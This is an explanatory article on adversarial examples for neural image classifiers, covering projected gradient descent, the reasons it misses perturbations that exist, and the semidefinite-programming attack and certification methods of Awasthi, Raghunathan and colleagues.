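# Semidefinite-programming attacks on neural networks and the adversarial examples that projected gradient descent misses

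## What are adversarial perturbations, PGD and semidefinite programs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In a typical demonstration, from Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, an image classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. An algorithm then computes a pattern of noise to change that label. When the noise is multiplied by 0.005, so that it hardly shows, and added to the photograph, the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence.

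The usual way to search for such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which sometimes fails even when a suitable change exists. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) tests a different search method, based on a semidefinite program, on small networks.

### The search

The most common definition of a "slight" change limits how much each pixel can change. An image x is a list of d pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A perturbation z is a list of d changes, each between −δ and δ for a fixed radius δ. The perturbed image x + z is an adversarial example for x if its pixel values are still between 0 and 1 and the classifier gets x right but x + z wrong.

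The cap applies to each pixel separately, so nothing limits how many pixels change. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in most of this work, has images of 784 pixels, and a radius of 0.3 lets all 784 change by 0.3 at once, which is plainly visible. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the per-pixel cap as a commonly used proxy for "imperceptible", which is hard to define formally. The proxy stops making sense when the radius is too large. Above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the digit from that.

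Now for what the attacker is trying to push up. A classifier of this kind computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Take the right class y and some wrong class j. The attack margin is the score of j minus the score of y. Suppose an image of a 4 gets a score of 7.1 for "4" and 5.6 for "9". The margin of "9" over "4" is then −1.5, and a perturbation that raises it above zero has fooled the network. So the search for a perturbation is this problem:

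maximise f_j(x + z) − f_y(x + z), where −δ ≤ z_i ≤ δ and 0 ≤ x_i + z_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

Here f_j and f_y are the two scores. The constraints limit each pixel to an interval, and these intervals form a box with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. The attacker knows all the network's weights (the white-box setting). With ten digits there are nine wrong classes, each with a margin, and an adversarial example exists if any margin is above zero somewhere in the box. A targeted attack tries to raise one chosen margin above zero.

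If the scores were linear in the pixels, the best perturbation would be easy to find. Each pixel would have a weight w_i, the amount by which the margin rises per unit increase in that pixel. The best perturbation would raise every pixel with a positive weight by δ and lower every pixel with a negative weight by δ. Ignoring pixels that hit 0 or 1, this would increase the margin by δ times the sum of the |w_i|. With 784 weights of size 0.01 and a radius of δ = 0.1, these small contributions would add up to 0.78.

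Real networks are not linear. The simplest interesting case, and the one that matters most here, is the two-layer ReLU network, which has one hidden layer between input and output. Its score for class i is

f_i(x) = V_i · σ(Wx), with σ(t) = max(0, t).

The matrix W has one row of weights for each hidden unit. Multiplying W by the image gives one number per unit, and σ replaces the negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the resulting numbers, weighted by the entries of the row V_i. An extra input fixed at 1 accounts for any constant terms. The network that Awasthi and colleagues attacked has 784 inputs, 1024 hidden units and 10 outputs.

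The attack margin is the difference between two scores, v · σ(Wx), where v = V_j − V_y. Each hidden unit contributes nothing when it is off and a linear term when it is on. As long as no unit switches, the margin is linear and the easy solution above applies. But units do switch as z moves around the box, and each switch bends the margin upward if the unit's entry in v is positive and downward if it is negative. The margin can therefore have many local maxima, and finding the highest is computationally intractable in general.

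### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes the solution for the linear case and applies it in small steps, recomputing the weights as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the right class falls, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel brightens. The procedure goes like this:

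1. Pick a random starting point in the box around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Clip each pixel back to the interval from x_i − δ to x_i + δ, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then check whether the network misclassifies the result.
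5. If it doesn't, start again from another random point, as often as the budget allows.

In symbols, one step is

x(t+1) = clip to [0, 1] of ( clip to [x − δ, x + δ] of ( x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t), y) ) ).

The formula in Mądry and colleagues has a single projection onto the set of allowed perturbations; the outer clip only ensures that the result is still an image. PGD is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. This form of PGD doesn't target a particular wrong class. A targeted version instead lowers the loss for a chosen class.

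For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel can therefore move at most 0.4 in one run, which is enough to get from the middle of its interval to either end but not from one end to the other. The fast gradient sign method, the crudest relative of PGD, takes a single step of size δ from the original image. Even this one step reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4% on the MNIST test images.

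The same paper used the attack to build a defence, adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training first attacks each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed version. The aim is to minimise the average of the *worst* loss in each image's box. Nobody can compute that worst loss exactly at scale, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate it, with one random start per image because training returns to each image later. The same convolutional network, trained this way, kept 93.2% accuracy against the 40-step attack. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the loss PGD finds may be well below the highest in the box. Training therefore can't distinguish weights for which no damaging perturbation exists from weights for which PGD merely misses it, since both can give equally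 low training loss.

### Relaxations and semidefinite programs

PGD looks for the maximum by trying points inside the box, while a relaxation bounds that maximum from above. A relaxation replaces the hard problem with an easier one that allows every solution of the original, with the same values, and possibly others. Adding candidates can't lower the maximum, so the maximum of the easier problem is at least as large as that of the hard one.

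Semidefinite programs supply relaxations of this kind for quadratic problems, where the quantity to maximise consists of products of pairs of variables. An example with two variables is enough to see how. Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and maximise

g(a, b) = −a − b − ab.

The function g is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so it reaches its maximum at at least one of the four corners. Its value is −3 at a = b = 1 and 1 at the other three corners, so the true maximum is 1.

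To relax the problem, first write every term as a product of two things: −1·a − 1·b − a·b. Then replace the three numbers 1, a and b by three vectors u₀, u₁ and u₂. The vector u₀ has length exactly one and the other two have length at most one. Ordinary products become inner products (the lengths of two vectors times the cosine of the angle between them), and the problem turns into

maximise −u₀·u₁ − u₀·u₂ − u₁·u₂.

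The relaxation is valid because it still allows every choice of a and b. Setting u₁ = a·u₀ and u₂ = b·u₀ puts all the vectors on one line and gives exactly g(a, b). But the vectors can also leave the line, and here that gives a higher value. If the three are unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each inner product is −1/2 and the value is 3/2. No other arrangement gives more. The squared length of u₀ + u₁ + u₂ cannot be negative, and it equals the three squared lengths (at most 3 together) plus twice the sum of the inner products, so that sum is at least −3/2. The relaxed maximum is therefore 3/2, while the true maximum is 1.

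This is a slightly altered version of an example from Goemans and Williamson's *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, which brought semidefinite programs into the design of approximation algorithms in the 1990s. Their problem was to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. For a triangle, the best split cuts 2 sides, while the relaxation gives 9/4. Adding 3 to each of the two maxima of g and halving the results gives the same two numbers.

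It may seem odd that vectors should be easier to handle than plain numbers, and Gärtner and Matoušek (2012), in *Approximation Algorithms and Semidefinite Programming*, admit that it is counterintuitive. The gain comes from one more substitution. Forget the vectors themselves and keep only a table of their inner products. For the 120-degree solution the table is this matrix:

```
  1    −1/2   −1/2
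−1/2     1    −1/2
−1/2   −1/2     1
```

The diagonal holds the squared lengths, and the quantity to maximise is minus the sum of the three entries above the diagonal, which is linear in the entries. The matrix must also be a table of inner products of vectors, and a symmetric matrix is one if and only if it has no negative eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn.) The matrix above has eigenvalues 0, 3/2 and 3/2, so it qualifies. If every off-diagonal entry were −1, g would be 3, but that matrix has an eigenvalue of −1. No three vectors produce it, because three vectors can't all point in opposite directions from each other.

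A semidefinite program (SDP) is the problem of maximising a linear function of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and obeys some linear constraints, such as the limits on the diagonal here. Any weighted average of two matrices that meet these conditions also meets them, so the set of candidates is convex. When a linear function is maximised over a convex set, a point that no small move can improve is the best point overall. Under mild technical conditions, algorithms can solve SDPs to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, but large SDPs are still slow to solve in practice.

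The construction also works for any number of variables. A quadratic in d pixel changes needs d + 1 vectors, and a radius of δ becomes the condition that each pixel's vector has a squared length of at most δ². The attack margin of a ReLU network is not a quadratic, but it can be rewritten so that the same construction applies.

However, the solution may not correspond to any actual choice of numbers. In the matrix above, the entries for a and b are both −1/2, so their product should be 1/4, but the entry for ab is −1/2. A further step, called rounding, is needed to turn such a matrix into a usable perturbation.

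### Attacked, certified, undecided

For any image and any wrong class, the pieces line up in a chain, which Raghunathan and colleagues use in a slightly longer form:

margin that an attack reaches ≤ true maximum margin ≤ maximum of the SDP.

If the attack finds a point in the box with a positive margin, that point is an adversarial example, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. If the largest margin it finds is negative, that shows almost nothing, because the attack has tried only some of the infinitely many points in the box. The SDP maximum is an upper bound on the margin over the whole box, so a negative one is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the radius can move the image into that class. A positive SDP maximum proves nothing, because the true maximum may still be negative.

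The toy problem shows each case if the margin is g(a, b) minus some constant:

| Constant subtracted | True maximum | SDP maximum | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the attack a = b = −1 succeeds |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | safe, but the SDP can't prove it |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | certified |

A certificate for the image needs all nine SDP maxima to be negative, because an attacker needs only one of the nine margins to become positive. A solver that stops early may return a matrix whose value is below the SDP's maximum, so a slightly negative value from an unfinished run does not prove that the maximum is negative. Raghunathan and colleagues deal with this by using the dual, a related minimisation problem in which every trial solution, even a poor one, gives a valid upper bound on the SDP's maximum.

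The same logic holds for a whole test set. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and an attack can only give an upper bound on it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the same adversarially trained MNIST network with different numbers of steps and starts. With a single start, the network's accuracy was the 93.2% above at 40 steps and 91.8% at 100 steps. With 20 starts, it was 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100 steps. These runs show only that the network's robust accuracy is no higher than 89.3%.

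Certificates give the estimate from below. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a 4.2% error rate on unaltered MNIST images, and proved that no attack of radius 0.1 could push the error above 35%, which puts its robust accuracy at 65% or more. (That is a different network at a much smaller radius, so the 65% and the 89.3% do not bracket the same quantity.)

An image that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation falls into one of three categories. It is *attacked* if a search has found an adversarial example, *certified* if the relaxation has a negative maximum for every wrong class, and *undecided* otherwise. An undecided image either has an adversarial example that no search has found, or has none but the relaxation is too loose to prove it. An image on which PGD has failed (a PGD-fail image) may belong to any of the three categories, because another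 attack may still succeed on it.

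## Why can PGD miss a perturbation that exists?

Awasthi and colleagues ran their semidefinite attack on MNIST images where PGD had failed at a radius of 0.3, and found adversarial examples for about 30% of them. PGD can miss a perturbation for several reasons, and the simplest can be seen in a network with a single input.

### Two peaks

Suppose the image is one number and the perturbation z can be anything from −1 to 1. The network has two hidden units, both of which depend on t = 0.2 + z, and the attack margin is

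margin = max(0, t) + 2 · max(0, −t) − 1.3.

| z | First unit | Second unit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The margin is a V-shaped function of z with its lowest point at z = −0.2. PGD starts at the unperturbed image, z = 0, and takes steps of 0.1. The slope there is +1, so PGD increases z and reaches z = 1 after ten steps. The margin is now −0.1, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Every further step pushes z past 1 and clipping returns it to 1, so the attack fails, although z = −1 would have given a margin of +0.3.

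Taking more steps or changing the step size doesn't help here, because the slope is positive everywhere to the right of −0.2, so a step of any length goes right. A different starting point can help. A uniformly random start lands to the left of −0.2 with probability 0.4, and from there PGD moves to z = −1 and succeeds. Ten random starts would all fail only about 0.6% of the time.

Random restarts stop working as the number of pixels grows. Take 20 pixels, far fewer than the 784 in an MNIST image. Give each its own pair of hidden units, and let the margin be the sum of the 20 V shapes minus a threshold. A pixel contributes 1.6 at its left end and 1.2 at its right end, so the sum is 32 with all 20 at the left and 31.6 with one of them at the right. If the threshold is 31.8, the only adversarial examples are at or very near the all-left corner. The slope in each pixel doesn't depend on the other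 pixels, so PGD reaches that corner only if all 20 pixels start to the left of −0.2, which has a probability of 0.4^20, or about 1 in 90 million.

This problem is hard only for a method that follows the local slope. Trying each pixel at both ends of its range while holding the others fixed would find the corner in 40 evaluations. But in a real network the pixels interact, and no such shortcut works in general.

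### Units that pass no gradient

The second hidden unit has the larger weight and leads to the adversarial example. But at z = 0 its input is −0.2, so its ReLU is off and has slope zero. The unit adds nothing to the gradient, and PGD takes the same step it would take if the unit didn't exist. If every hidden unit is off, the whole gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, call this "wrong blocking". It does the most damage when a unit is only just off and switching it on would raise the loss a lot. They also describe the reverse case, "over transmission", in which a unit is only just on and the gradient indicates a gain from lowering its input, but the gain stops once the input reaches zero. Their fix changes the gradient calculation for about the worst 1% of the affected units, letting the gradient through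 in the first case and blocking it in the second. In the one-input network, letting the blocked gradient through at z = 0 adds −2 to the slope of +1, so the step goes left, towards the adversarial example.

On real networks the gain was modest. Liu and colleagues attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured the Euclidean length, not the per-pixel size, of the perturbation each attack needed. For an iterated attack that is essentially PGD without the random start, the repair shrank the average perturbation by 1.0% to 6.9%. For another well-known attack, it made the perturbations slightly larger on two of the five networks. Blocked gradients do mislead attacks, but repairing them one step at a time has little effect on the size of the perturbations found.

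### A loss that is flat, or measures the wrong thing

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss and not the attack margin itself. To compute this loss, one turns the scores into probabilities, giving each class e to the power of its score divided by the total over all classes. The loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the right class, and its gradient is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇f_y + the sum of p_i · ∇f_i over the wrong classes i.

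When the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1, all the other p_i are almost 0, and every term in the gradient is close to 0. The image of a 4 from before scores 7.1 for "4" and 5.6 for "9". Ignoring the other digits, the probability of "4" is 82% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes no decision on any image, so the network is exactly as robust as it was. But the lead is now 150 and the probability of "9" is about 10^−65, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero in every pixel, and PGD stays where it is.

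Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found published defences on which PGD missed perturbations that exist. One was a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. An improved version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss to guide its search lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The same procedure with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. On another defence, accuracy was 89.48% under the attack with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the attack with the other loss.

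Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is the largest attack margin divided by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. Multiplying all scores by a constant multiplies both parts, so the loss stays the same. (The figures above come from a variant that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.)

Cross-entropy can favour the wrong point even where it isn't flat. Suppose one perturbation leaves the right digit at a score of 0 and all nine others at −0.1. The network is still right, but p_y is only 11% and the loss is 2.2. A second perturbation leaves the right digit at 0, raises one wrong digit to 0.5 and lowers the other eight to −10. It fools the network, but p_y is 38% and the loss is only 0.97, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation over the second.

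Using the margin directly as the attack's objective avoids both problems in principle, but it can cause another because the margin is a difference of two scores. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, lists "imbalanced gradients" as a separate cause of failure, in which the gradient of one term overwhelms the other and misdirects the attack. It reports that an attack built to handle the two terms separately did better than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks described below, on 16 of 20 defences.

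### Steps, cycles and restarts

Croce and Hein also blamed the fixed step size, because long steps overshoot, short ones explore little, and the right length depends on the network. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. They compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

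Averaged over the 43 networks, the strongest PGD version left 54.84% accuracy with cross-entropy, and APGD left 54.00%. Switching the PGD version's loss from cross-entropy to the plain attack margin reduced accuracy to 50.42%. For these networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy about five times as much as changing the step.

A fixed step size can also trap PGD in a loop, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each step depends only on the current point, so if the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. This can happen when a pixel's best value lies between two values one step apart, so that the gradient changes sign at every step and the pixel alternates between them. The researchers ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on 12 robust networks and stopped each run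 when it began to repeat. On most networks, this saved between 40% and 96% of the steps without changing the outcome of any attack. When PGD succeeded, it typically needed about three steps. On two of the 12 networks, though, most of the failed runs did not enter a loop within 1,000 steps.

Doldo and colleagues tried restarting from a new random point after each loop on seven networks, and gained at most 0.34 percentage points. They also report that plain PGD beat APGD on five of the seven, sometimes by 10 points, which contradicts Croce and Hein. On one network, their APGD run left 69.35% accuracy, whereas Croce and Hein had reduced it to 61.74% at the same radius with a smaller budget. More computation should not make an attack 7.6 points weaker, so the later run was probably set up incorrectly.

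Such faults are common enough to count as a separate cause of missed perturbations. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks combined. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss often cause these differences.

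How much do extra steps buy when everything works? Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *WITCHcraft*, measured this on the two adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. On CIFAR-10, going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy from 47.04% to 45.29%, and ten restarts of 20 steps gave 45.21%. They also tried drawing a random step size for each pixel at each step. On the MNIST network, at a radius of 0.3, this helped more than running PGD five times as long:

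| Attack on the released MNIST network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps (Chiang and colleagues) | 92.52% |
| PGD, 500 steps (Chiang and colleagues) | 91.91% |
| Random step sizes, 100 steps (Chiang and colleagues) | 91.68% |
| Random step sizes, 500 steps (Chiang and colleagues) | 91.00% |
| APGD, cross-entropy (Croce and Hein) | 90.57% |
| Square Attack (Croce and Hein) | 88.56% |
| AutoAttack (Croce and Hein) | 88.50% |

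Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help. On CIFAR-10 it was usually the weakest of the attacks that Croce and Hein ran, but it was the strongest on eight of their nine MNIST networks and tied for strongest on the ninth. One would expect this if the local slope on these MNIST networks often leads to the wrong peak, as in the 20-pixel example.

AutoAttack, in the last row, is Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 networks from published papers and measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

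On the MNIST network in the table, the other attacks in the battery succeeded on about 2% of the images that survived APGD, far below the 30% that Awasthi and colleagues found. Their network had a single fully connected hidden layer instead of convolutions. They don't say how many steps or restarts their PGD attack used, so some of its misses may have come from using too few.

### Counterexamples that nothing finds

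The last cause is that the adversarial examples may fill only a tiny part of the box, and a better loss or step rule does little to help with this. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such networks for *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists. They needed networks that certainly have an adversarial example, but one that an ordinary attack won't find.

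They began with small random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, each with a random label from two classes. For half of the inputs, they picked a random perturbation with every coordinate at 98% or more of the radius, so close to a corner of the box, and designated the perturbed input as a counterexample. They then trained the network with a loss that had two conflicting parts. The first trained the network to misclassify the planted counterexamples, but only by a small margin (0.01), because a larger one made them easier for attacks to find. The second was adversarial training against PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, which removed the counterexamples that PGD could find. They also kept training on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds, so that the network stayed resistant to earlier attacks as it learned to resist new ones.

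They then attacked every planted input with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They kept only the inputs on which all of these attacks failed, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. These 206 come from 25 of the 26 networks, and 22 networks have at least seven each. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and small transformer designs, so the effect doesn't depend on one architecture.

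The surviving points lie extremely close to the decision boundary. In two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far one has to move from a planted point before the network classifies the input correctly again. The average was 0.00026 in a network with a radius of 0.5, and 0.00073 in one with a radius of 0.2. The first network has 25 inputs, so if the misclassified region were a box reaching 0.00026 in each direction, it would take up about 10^−82 of the volume of the full box. A random start has practically no chance of landing in it, and adversarial training works against any slope that would lead PGD there from further away.

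The verifiers mostly failed to find the planted points too, and three well-known ones declared some of these inputs safe, which exposed real bugs.

These results prove that a network can have adversarial examples that very thorough gradient attacks miss. They don't show how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues planted the examples deliberately. An ordinary MNIST network has no planted examples, although adversarial training does apply the same pressure as the second half of their method.

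### The case for PGD

Mądry and colleagues had good reasons to trust PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, which were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image, yet the final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, but admitted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. A semidefinite program works from the network's full set of weights, so its success wouldn't contradict their conjecture.

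The 100,000 restarts are only weak evidence against such maxima, because the 20-pixel network would produce the same pattern. It has about a million local maxima, one at each corner of the box. PGD runs from random starts end with margins clustered around −4.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and two such end points lie about 88 degrees apart as seen from the centre. The best of 100,000 runs would most likely reach −1.0 or −0.6. A histogram of the results would look well concentrated and give no sign of the corner at +0.2. The experiment still has some value, since a single restart with a far higher loss would have refuted the conjecture and none appeared, but it can't rule out a maximum that random starts almost never lead to.

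Gradient methods also provably succeed under certain conditions. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most such networks, gradient descent with small enough steps flips the sign of the output for most inputs, after moving a distance of roughly the input's length divided by the square root of its dimension. Only a few hidden units switch off within that distance, so the gradient stays above a fixed size and the search can't get stuck at a flat spot or local optimum. The output also starts close enough to zero for this short move to change its sign.

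The theorem partly explains why ordinary networks are so easy to attack. It explains less about the networks on which PGD fails, because adversarially trained weights are far from random, the theorem uses Euclidean rather than per-pixel distance, and the first layer of Awasthi and colleagues' network widens from 784 inputs to 1024 units.

In 2023, Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* gave a guarantee for PGD itself. It covers two-layer networks with two classes and leaky ReLU units, which output t when t is positive and αt when it is negative, so no unit is ever completely off. Their PGD maximizes a reflected loss. If s is the score in favour of the right class, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−s) and the reflected loss is −log(1 + e^s). Both rise as s falls, so their gradients point in the same direction. But when the network is confidently right,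 as it is when an attack begins, cross-entropy is nearly flat and the reflected loss is at its steepest.

Under the theorem, if some perturbation fools the network by at least β, PGD finds a point where the probability of the wrong class is at least half its value at that perturbation, minus an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. Half of a probability is at most 50%, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the label will flip.

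The condition on β is also demanding, since β must be at least 2(1 − α) · νκ√m. Here ν is the (Euclidean) radius, m is the number of hidden units and κ is the size of the output weights, with the hidden weights scaled to a total length of 1. Moving a distance ν can't change the score of such a network by more than νκ√m. If the image starts out correctly classified, β must therefore be smaller than νκ√m, and the condition can hold only if α is above 1/2. The theorem therefore covers units that are closer to a straight line than to a ReLU, for which α is 0. As far as Mianjy and Arora know, it is the first convergence guarantee for PGD attacks on such networks, but it doesn't apply to the networks in question here.

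### What researchers run now

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for robust classifiers. Researchers often trim it to save computing time. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps both APGD attacks and Square Attack, drops FAB, tests a quarter of the images and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. The paper acknowledges that this reduced attack misses some borderline images. Plain PGD is also still used. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran it with 20 steps and three restarts on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and concluded that 20 steps were enough because the loss levelled off before step 20. But the loss also levels off in the one-input network, where PGD ends up at the wrong end of the allowed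 range.

*AttackBench* (2024) systematically compares gradient attacks and limits each to the same number of queries to the network. Cinà and colleagues summarise its results for 102 attacks on nine networks, where APGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD did consistently best. Doldo and colleagues found plain PGD with a fixed step within 1 point of RobustBench's ensemble on all but one of their ImageNet networks, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. All these comparisons use the best known attack as their reference, so they can't count the perturbations that every attack misses.

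## How is the search for a perturbation written as a semidefinite program?

PGD and similar attacks move through the box one step at a time. Awasthi and colleagues instead rewrote the attack margin so that an SDP could bound it over the whole box at once. An SDP can relax a problem built from products of pairs of variables. The margin of a two-layer network, v · σ(W(x + z)), is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so most of the reformulation is turning those ReLUs into products.

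### From ReLUs to products

The rewriting starts from the identity relu(t) = (|t| + t)/2. For example, t = 3 gives (3 + 3)/2 = 3, and t = −3 gives (3 − 3)/2 = 0.

Let t_k = W_k · (x + z) be the input to hidden unit k. Let q_k be that unit's entry in v, which is its weight in the wrong class's score minus its weight in the right class's score. The attack margin is then

½ Σ q_k |t_k| + ½ Σ q_k t_k.

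The second sum is linear in z, so it is easy to handle. In the first sum, each unit with q_k ≥ 0 (a raising unit) adds a multiple of |t_k| to the margin, and each unit with q_k < 0 (a lowering unit) subtracts one.

Lowering units are easy because −|t| has a single peak, at t = 0, which any local search will reach. Raising units are harder because |t| is V-shaped, and the search has to choose between its two high ends. It can't choose separately for each unit, because hundreds of raising units share the same 784 pixels.

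Awasthi and colleagues replaced each raising |t| with the maximum of y · t over all y between −1 and 1. This maximum equals |t| because the best y is 1 when t is positive and −1 when t is negative. The attack already maximises over z, so it can maximise over y as well. The lowering units keep their absolute values because −|t| is the *minimum* of y · t, and a problem that maximises over some variables and minimises over others is no longer a plain maximisation.

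To tidy up, multiply each row W_k by ½|q_k|. Put the results for the raising units into a matrix A and those for the lowering units into a matrix B. The search for a perturbation becomes

maximise yᵀAz + c₁ · z + c₂ · y − Σ |β_k + B_k · z| + c₀, where −δ ≤ z_i ≤ δ and −1 ≤ y_k ≤ 1.

This is problem (18) in the paper. The vectors c₂ = Ax and β = Bx contain the scaled inputs of the hidden units at the unperturbed image, c₁ is ½vᵀW, and c₀ is c₁ · x. The first term is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of y and z when the other is fixed. The next two terms are linear, and the last term subtracts the sum over the lowering units. Nothing has been approximated yet, so the maximum is still the true maximum of the attack margin over the box.

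(The paper's proof deals with two classes and drops a minus sign from c₁ and c₀, which matters when the image belongs to the first class. Taking v as wrong class minus right class avoids the problem. The script that the researchers released, *full_sdp_attack_pgdfail.py*, does it this way.)

A real network has both lowering and raising units. If all of them were lowering, A would be empty and the problem would be an easy linear program, and if all were raising, B would be empty and the problem would be a quadratic of the kind that SDPs are known to handle well.

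The rewriting alone doesn't rescue a local search. Take the one-input network from before, where t = 0.2 + z and z runs from −1 to 1. Its margin is max(0, t) + 2 · max(0, −t) − 1.3, and the identity turns this into

margin = 1.5|t| − 0.5t − 1.3.

Choosing y = 1 gives the right-hand branch of the V, t − 1.3, and y = −1 gives the left-hand branch, −2t − 1.3. Suppose a search alternates between finding the best y for the current z and finding the best z for that y. At z = 0 the input t is 0.2, so the best y is 1, and the best z for that y is 1. At z = 1 the best y is still 1, so the search is stuck at a margin of −0.1, the same point where PGD got stuck.

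### From numbers to vectors

The relaxation follows the earlier recipe for quadratic problems, with vectors in place of variables and inner products in place of products.

| In problem (18) | In the SDP | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| the number 1 | a vector u₀ | length exactly 1 |
| the change z_i in pixel i | a vector u_i | squared length at most δ² |
| the variable y_k of a raising unit | a vector v_k | length at most 1 |
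| the absolute value for a lowering unit | a number r_k | at least β_k + Σ B_ki (u_i · u₀), and at least minus that amount |

The SDP then reads

maximise Σ A_ki (v_k · u_i) + Σ c₁ᵢ (u_i · u₀) + Σ c₂ₖ (v_k · u₀) − Σ r_k + c₀.

As in the earlier two-variable example, the limits on the numbers determine the limits on the vectors' lengths, and u₀ turns each linear term into a product.

The slack variable r_k represents an absolute value. Linear constraints can't force r_k to equal that value, but they can keep it at or above both a quantity and its negative. Since r_k enters the objective with a minus sign, maximising the objective lowers r_k to the larger of the two, which is the absolute value.

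The maximum can't fall in this step, because every ordinary perturbation z is still allowed. If y is the best choice for z, u_i = z_i · u₀, v_k = y_k · u₀, and each r_k is the true absolute value, then the objective equals the attack margin at z. These vectors all lie on one line, so their table of inner products has rank one (every row is a multiple of the first). The SDP drops the rank-one condition. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also drops it in a related SDP, because the rank-one tables don't form a convex set.

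The extra candidates let raising units output more than a ReLU would. Let w_k be the vector version of a hidden unit's input, the sum over pixels of W_ki (x_i u₀ + u_i). For given pixel vectors, the best v_k points in the same direction as w_k. A raising unit then outputs (|w_k| + w_k · u₀)/2, which is the identity ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2 with the length of w_k in place of the absolute value. A lowering unit outputs max(0, w_k · u₀), the ordinary ReLU of the component along u₀. If w_k has a component perpendicular to u₀, its length is greater than |w_k · u₀|, so a raising unit outputs more than the ReLU would, while a lowering unit is unaffected. All the slack in the relaxation therefore favours the attacker, as an upper bound requires.

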